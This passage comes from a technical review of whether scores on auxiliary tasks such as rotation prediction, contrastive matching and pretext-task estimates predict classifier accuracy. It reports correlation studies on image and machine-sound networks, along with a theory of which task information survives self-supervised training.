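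They compared 61 networks on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, and 43 on ImageNet. The table gives the Spearman correlation between accuracy on each auxiliary task and the linear probe's accuracy:

| Dataset | Rotation | Jigsaw | Colorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.966 | 0.919 | 0.612 |
| SVHN | 0.948 | 0.904 | 0.806 |
| ImageNet | 0.986 | 0.881 | 0.627 |

When Reed and colleagues reused the ImageNet networks for object detection on another dataset, rotation accuracy predicted performance better than ImageNet classification accuracy did, with rank correlations of 0.968 and 0.936.

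Replacing the single-layer rotation head with a two-layer one raised rotation accuracy by 3.4 points on average but lowered the CIFAR-10 correlation from 0.966 to 0.904. Reed and colleagues argue that a larger head can learn rotation features of its own, so its score depends less on the features it is supposed to test. They cite Kolesnikov, Zhai and Beyer (2019), who trained whole networks on rotation and found that rotation accuracy did not correlate with classification accuracy across architectures.

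This may also explain the results Deng and colleagues found with five networks. Joint training adjusts the backbone to predict rotation, so the rotation score partly measures how well a network design learns that task. A frozen backbone isn't trained on rotation, so the score can only reflect what it learned from other training. But Liu and colleagues also trained whole networks on rotation and still found high correlations, so this can't be the full explanation.

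Using a single architecture does not seem essential. In a smaller CIFAR-10 test with three designs, the correlation was 0.921 across all the networks, close to the 0.914 to 0.957 for the individual designs. But all three designs were ResNet variants, and the mismatch in Deng and colleagues' table is between ResNets and VGG networks.

The near-perfect correlations also come from a mixture of good and bad networks, since some had trained only briefly or with a single kind of alteration. At the top of the ImageNet ranking, the network with the highest rotation accuracy was not the best classifier. The network trained with MoCo's standard alterations identified 76.7% of rotations, against 73.6% for the best network from Reed and colleagues' method, but its linear probe was slightly less accurate (64.2% against 64.4%).

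Contrastive accuracy was a poor way to rank these networks. When Reed and colleagues trained one network with each type of alteration, the network with the best features had a middling contrastive accuracy, so choosing the network with the highest or lowest accuracy would have missed it. CAME avoids this problem when it follows one network across test sets and keeps the alterations fixed. But its score would not fairly compare networks trained with different alterations, because weak alterations make the copies easy to match.

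A related weakness of rotation prediction, noted in *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023), is that it can only be used to evaluate networks that haven't been trained to ignore rotation. The developer of a cell classifier, for example, might deliberately train the network to produce the same features for a cell whatever its orientation. If that training succeeded, rotation accuracy would be low as a result.

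Their alternative needs no auxiliary task. It measures how many directions the network's output vectors effectively use, by computing the singular values of the matrix of outputs, dividing them by their sum to get shares p₁, p₂ and so on, and taking

exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ).

The score is 4 if the outputs spread evenly over four directions and close to 1 if a single direction dominates. Garrido and colleagues found that a high score was necessary for good performance but did not guarantee it. They advise using the score only to compare training runs of the same method, so it doesn't solve the problem of comparing very different networks either.

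### Doing well on a task that does not matter

A network can be good at an auxiliary task that has little to do with the main one. *Quantitative Estimation of Target Task Performance from Unsupervised Pretext Task* (2025) separates how well a network performs the auxiliary task from how closely that task relates to the main one. It compares auxiliary tasks to find which will produce the best classifier, whereas the other studies compare networks on a given task.

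The paper tests 115 tasks, made from 11 types of image alteration at different strengths. Each task trains a network to give the same output for two altered copies of an image. Rotation is one of the alterations, but here the network has to ignore it instead of identifying it. The estimate of classification accuracy is the product of three shares:

- Learnability is the share of images on which the network gives matching outputs after brief training.
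- Reliability is the share of those images whose class survives the alteration, as judged by a classifier trained on a few labelled examples.
- Completeness is the share of the remaining images on which the auxiliary network and that small classifier choose the same class. The auxiliary network chooses the class whose average features are nearest.

If the shares are 90%, 95% and 60% (invented figures), the estimate is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.60, or about 51%. In theory this is a lower limit on accuracy, because it counts every image that fails any check as an error.

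With 50 labelled and 500 unlabelled CIFAR-10 images, the estimates had a correlation of 0.820 with the accuracy that networks reached after full self-supervised training. On Office-31, where the labelled and unlabelled pictures came from different sources, it was the 0.674 mentioned earlier. The paper also measured how well each share predicts CIFAR-10 accuracy by itself:

| Used for the estimate | Correlation with actual accuracy |
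|---|---|
| Learnability | 0.224 |
| Reliability | 0.704 |
| Completeness | 0.727 |
| All three | 0.820 |

Learnability, the closest of the three quantities to auxiliary accuracy, accounts for only about 5% of the variation. The other two are useful, but both require labels. How well networks perform on an auxiliary task is therefore probably a poor guide to choosing one. This doesn't contradict the rotation results, where the task stays the same and the test images change.

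The method's success also varied with the training setup. Its correlation ranged from 0.453 to 0.668 across four widely used self-supervised methods, and was 0.557 for SimCLR.

### Auxiliary scores in machine-sound monitoring

Factories can use microphones to detect faulty machines, but recordings of faults are scarce. Developers therefore train networks on normal sounds with a substitute task and hope the features will also reveal faults. *Quantitative Analysis of Proxy Tasks for Anomalous Sound Detection* (Shin and Lee, 2026) tested whether networks that score better on the substitute task also detect faults better.

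One study compared five families of methods for extracting features from machine sounds: reconstructing a sound, classifying which machine made it, separating it from background noise, contrastive learning, and using networks already trained on general audio. It froze the features and measured fault detection on nine types of machine in three ways: with a linear probe on familiar operating conditions, with a linear probe on unfamiliar ones, and by how far a sound's features lay from those of normal sounds.

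The network that scored best on the substitute task was often not the best at detecting faults. The network that separated sounds most cleanly had an area under the curve of 0.628 in unfamiliar conditions, while another with a lower separation score reached 0.695. Among the networks trained on general audio, the one with the highest score on a standard sound-labelling benchmark reached 0.589 in familiar conditions, while one that scored 1.4 points lower reached 0.776.

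Differences in network design could explain such reversals, so Shin and Lee repeated the experiment with five sizes of one design, and the reversals remained. Among the five reconstruction networks, the one with the smallest reconstruction error did worst on both linear-probe tests, and the one with the largest error did best.

None of Shin and Lee's 21 rank correlations was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because each correlation covered only five to nine networks. Even a perfect ranking of five networks has a *p*-value of 0.017, which under their correction would be significant at the 5% level only if at least seven of the 21 tests had *p*-values that low. The reversals are better evidence because they show directly that choosing the top scorer can be a mistake.

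In the experiment with one design, machine classification with the ordinary cross-entropy loss produced the best features on all three measures of fault detection, but its score, an average F1, could not identify the best network. In the main experiment, that score varied only between 96.2% and 97.6% across ten networks, so it barely distinguished them.

### Which information survives training

Luthra, Bryant and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?*, explain mathematically why the same features can serve one main task well and another badly. They consider a network trained to give similar features to two altered copies of an image, and ask what those features retain about a main task with two equally common classes.

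Let *y* be +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and let η(x) be the average of *y* for images that look like *x*. In the idealised case, training keeps the *r* features ψ₁, …, ψᵣ that change least between the two copies, scaled to be uncorrelated with mean 0 and variance 1. The overlap βⱼ is the average of η(x) × ψⱼ(x), and the amount of the main task that survives is

B = β₁² + β₂² + … + βᵣ².

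B is 1 if the features capture the class completely and 0 if they contain no information about it that a linear head could use. If the overlaps are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, a network that keeps the first two features has a B of 0.8² + 0.5² = 0.89, and keeping the third would add 0.3² = 0.09.

B also determines how well the classes separate. The variance within the classes along the line between the two class averages, divided by the squared distance between those averages, is (1 − B)/(2B). This ratio is 0.056 when B is 0.9 and 0.5 when B is 0.5, so the classes overlap far more when B is lower.

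Luthra and colleagues measured B for 40 attributes of the faces in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. B approached 1 for the most recoverable attributes with a moderate number of features, but its average over all 40 was lower. A network has only one contrastive accuracy on a set of photographs, so we cannot tell from it which of the 40 attributes the network can recognise.

The theory applies better to frozen features than to joint training, because a network that also learns from labels can keep information that the auxiliary task would discard. The theory also doesn't cover distribution shift, and calculating B requires labels for the main task.

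### Choosing a task that tracks the main one

These studies suggest first checking what information an auxiliary task needs. A classifier that separates ripe fruit from unripe fruit relies on colour, while a contrastive task with heavy recolouring trains a network to ignore it. If a new camera distorts the colours, the network may still match recoloured copies of an image perfectly while misclassifying the fruit. Rotation prediction has a similar problem, since a green tomato is as easy to orient as a red one.

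The auxiliary score must also vary enough to be useful, and CAME's contrastive accuracy varied too little on corrupted CIFAR-100 images. A harder task might work better there, provided that lower scores reflect the features rather than an auxiliary head too weak to use them.

Shin and Lee recommend checking first whether a score distinguishes between networks, then whether the task produces useful features, and finally whether the ranking holds for other designs. To check accuracy estimates, a developer could also test on labelled sets with a kind of alteration that wasn't used to fit the line. Each candidate task requires training another network, so trying many would take a lot of computation.

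Someone who just needs to choose between two finished classifiers can label only the images on which they disagree. Where the classifiers give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so those images don't affect the comparison. If they disagree on 8% of 2,000 new images, labelling those 160 is enough to find out exactly which is more accurate on the whole set, and by how much.
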